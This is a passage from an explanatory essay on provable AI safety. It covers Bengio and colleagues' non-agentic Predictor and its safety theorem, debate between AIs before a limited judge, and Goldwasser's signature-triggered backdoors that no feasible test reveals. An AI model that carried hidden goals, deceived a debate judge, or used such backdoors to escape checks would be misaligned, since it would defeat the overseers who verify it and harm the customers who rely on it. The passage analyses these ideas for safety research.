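Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what happens in the world after someone uses its answers. The Predictor may forecast that an answer will cause a panic, but training can't reward it for causing or preventing one. Bengio and colleagues think that today's systems get hidden goals from imitating people and seeking their approval, and they designed these stages to avoid both. They specify what the rewriting program must achieve but don't supply one.

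#### The argument that it is accurate

The training objective reaches its minimum only when the Predictor's answers match Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computation the answers approach Pₙ, and the Predictor very rarely gives a confident answer to a question that Pₙ leaves uncertain. They assume that a correct model of the world is among the hypotheses, and that the Predictor learns what factual statements mean even in subjects where nearly all the data are things people have said. The argument doesn't limit the error after any given amount of training, so it doesn't provide the bound that the guard in the last example needed.

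#### The argument that it is safe

The safety argument is about imperfect Predictors. A Predictor is dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss, and prove:

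**P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R**

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictor is random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is instead 10¹², the theorem is still true, but the upper bound on that chance is 1, so it gives no protection.

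The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that a suitable C exists. It doesn't establish whether R and C are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either in practice.

They expect R to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users seriously, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each user, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, a fraction of only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all of them. They expect C to be small because training gives no reward for causing harm, so it would favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

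The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ holds only if the errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't assume that. A single flaw, such as a tendency to underestimate slow psychological harm, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million has that flaw, at least one in a million makes all 10,000 errors. Similarly, the two solar farms failed together because they ran the same software.

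The theorem requires R to be small in every band, including those with very low loss, where the Predictors are highly capable. A random Predictor is clearly unlikely to carry out a complicated plan, but this doesn't help much with the low-loss bands, because random Predictors almost never fall into them. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

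They answer several objections. One is that the Predictor might contain a hidden process with its own goal. They reply that such a process would still have to produce the same rare pattern of errors, but this is a good reply only if one hidden process can't easily produce the whole pattern. Another objection is that a system's answers may not reflect what it has worked out internally. They accept that they have only partly solved this problem, since some of the Predictor's internal states might have no equivalent in words.

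The formal definition of consequence-invariance also has a gap. It uses symmetries, which are rearrangements of the possible futures that preserve their prior probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and the Predictor's published forecasts affect its direction. A Predictor that respects left-right symmetry can't steer the point to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally towards −5. But it can steer the point to 0, which is its own mirror image.

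#### What the argument leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The result covers only hidden goals that arise in the Predictor itself. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile queries, groups of interacting Predictors, or the safety of agents that use the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by Pₙ, which may miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. A Predictor that makes the same mistake then counts as safe under the theorem.

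With unlimited computation, training could in principle reach Pₙ itself, and the shares of dangerous Predictors in the bands would no longer matter. Safety would still depend on the guardrail working well enough when it uses Pₙ, which Bengio and colleagues assume separately. Many answers that are each acceptable could together pose a serious risk. Designers would still have to define the harm and collect data that reveal the hazards.

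### Debate with a limited judge

Another approach accepts that people can't fully check an AI's reasoning and has a second AI look for mistakes. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AIs to debate in front of a human judge. They compared debate to a proof system in which the debaters have unlimited computation but the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play as well as possible, the judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

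The safety of the 300-bit machine is one such question, and a debate could settle it in about 300 rounds:

1. Alice claims that the machine can get from its starting state to an unsafe state within 2³⁰⁰ steps. Bob denies it.
2. Alice names the state that the machine is in halfway.
3. Bob chooses the half of the run that he thinks is impossible, and the debate continues about that half alone.
4. After 300 rounds, a single step is left. Alice names the input that causes it, and the judge checks whether the machine really takes that step.

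If the unsafe run exists, Alice can name a true halfway state every time, and the last step will be correct. If it doesn't exist, at least one half of every run she describes is impossible, and Bob can always choose an impossible half. The judge does very little work, but Bob may need an enormous amount of computation to know which half to choose.

Nayebi objects that the result fails when human judgement is an oracle, a source of answers that the debaters can consult but nobody can write down as a procedure. This is a serious problem for the related theorem that a single prover can convince a judge of anything in PSPACE. The proof of that theorem turns every step of the calculation into algebra, and nobody can do this with a person's opinion. The halving method is less vulnerable because the judge needs human judgement only for the final step. It still fails if people answer wrongly at that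 step, or differently each time.

Real debaters don't have unlimited computation either. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. Their method also allows for human answers that vary at random, and the judge needs to consult people only a few times. It works when the honest side can carry out the whole disputed calculation, and it requires roughly as much computation from that side as doing the calculation once.

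In many arguments, an honest debater can know that there is an error without being able to find it. Suppose a quick test shows that a huge number isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claims that each range contains no actual factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't find out which without factoring the number, which may be infeasible. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

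Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability without having to locate the flaw. The prover then has to show that some of the probabilities are too high or too low. The honest side can now win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The argument about factors isn't stable. If its thousand claims are independent and each is 99.9% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, but if each were certain, it would be 100%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover important questions that have only unstable arguments.

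### Behaviour that only unlimited computation could find

Some impossibility results apply only to real computers. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors showed how someone who trains a network for a customer could hide a backdoor in it. The altered network checks whether part of its input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If it is, the network gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the secret key can't produce a valid signature in a reasonable time, so no feasible number of tests will reveal the backdoor. For one simple type of network, they also described a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights.

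Yao uses a similar construction to argue that no alignment method can reliably remove such a trap from a capable system without breaking the cryptography. Both results assume that the checker has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are hard. A large enough finite computer could try every input to the network and find the backdoor. Unlimited computation therefore helps the defender, although it would also let an attacker forge the signatures that provable contracts rely on.

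Even on ordinary computers, these results limit only the search for backdoors in networks made by someone else. A customer who accepts only networks with a proof of the required property would reject any network whose backdoor violates that property. The remaining difficulty is proving the property for good networks that are large enough to be useful.

### The falling cost of proofs

Finding proofs is the part of the work that AI is making easier most quickly. Some of the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 come with a version that a computer can check, so a reader has to trust only the statement and the checker, but somebody still has to read the argument in the others.

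Proofs about software are closer to what a safety proof needs. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a language model had to write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, but on only 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of it. On an older set of Dafny problems that required only the proof, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

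Verina, another benchmark from 2025, also tests whether a model can write the specification. It has 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model at the time proved fewer than 5% of its programs correct in a single attempt, and only about half of its specifications captured exactly what the task required. Both benchmarks predate the strongest provers of 2026, so the proof scores are probably out of date. Errors in specifications matter more for safety, because a proof checker can't catch them.

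AI is also making verifiers easier to build. Two people built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, by using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for two months. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers from it. But like the other leading tools, it splits problems into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

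Ordinary code is easier to verify than a trained network because a programmer, or an AI, can write it with the proof in mind. The invariant of the 100-euro account is short because the program keeps a running total and checks it before every payment. Training doesn't give a network this kind of structure for a proof to use. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most with Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace trained networks with ordinary code, if an AI can extract what the networks have learned.
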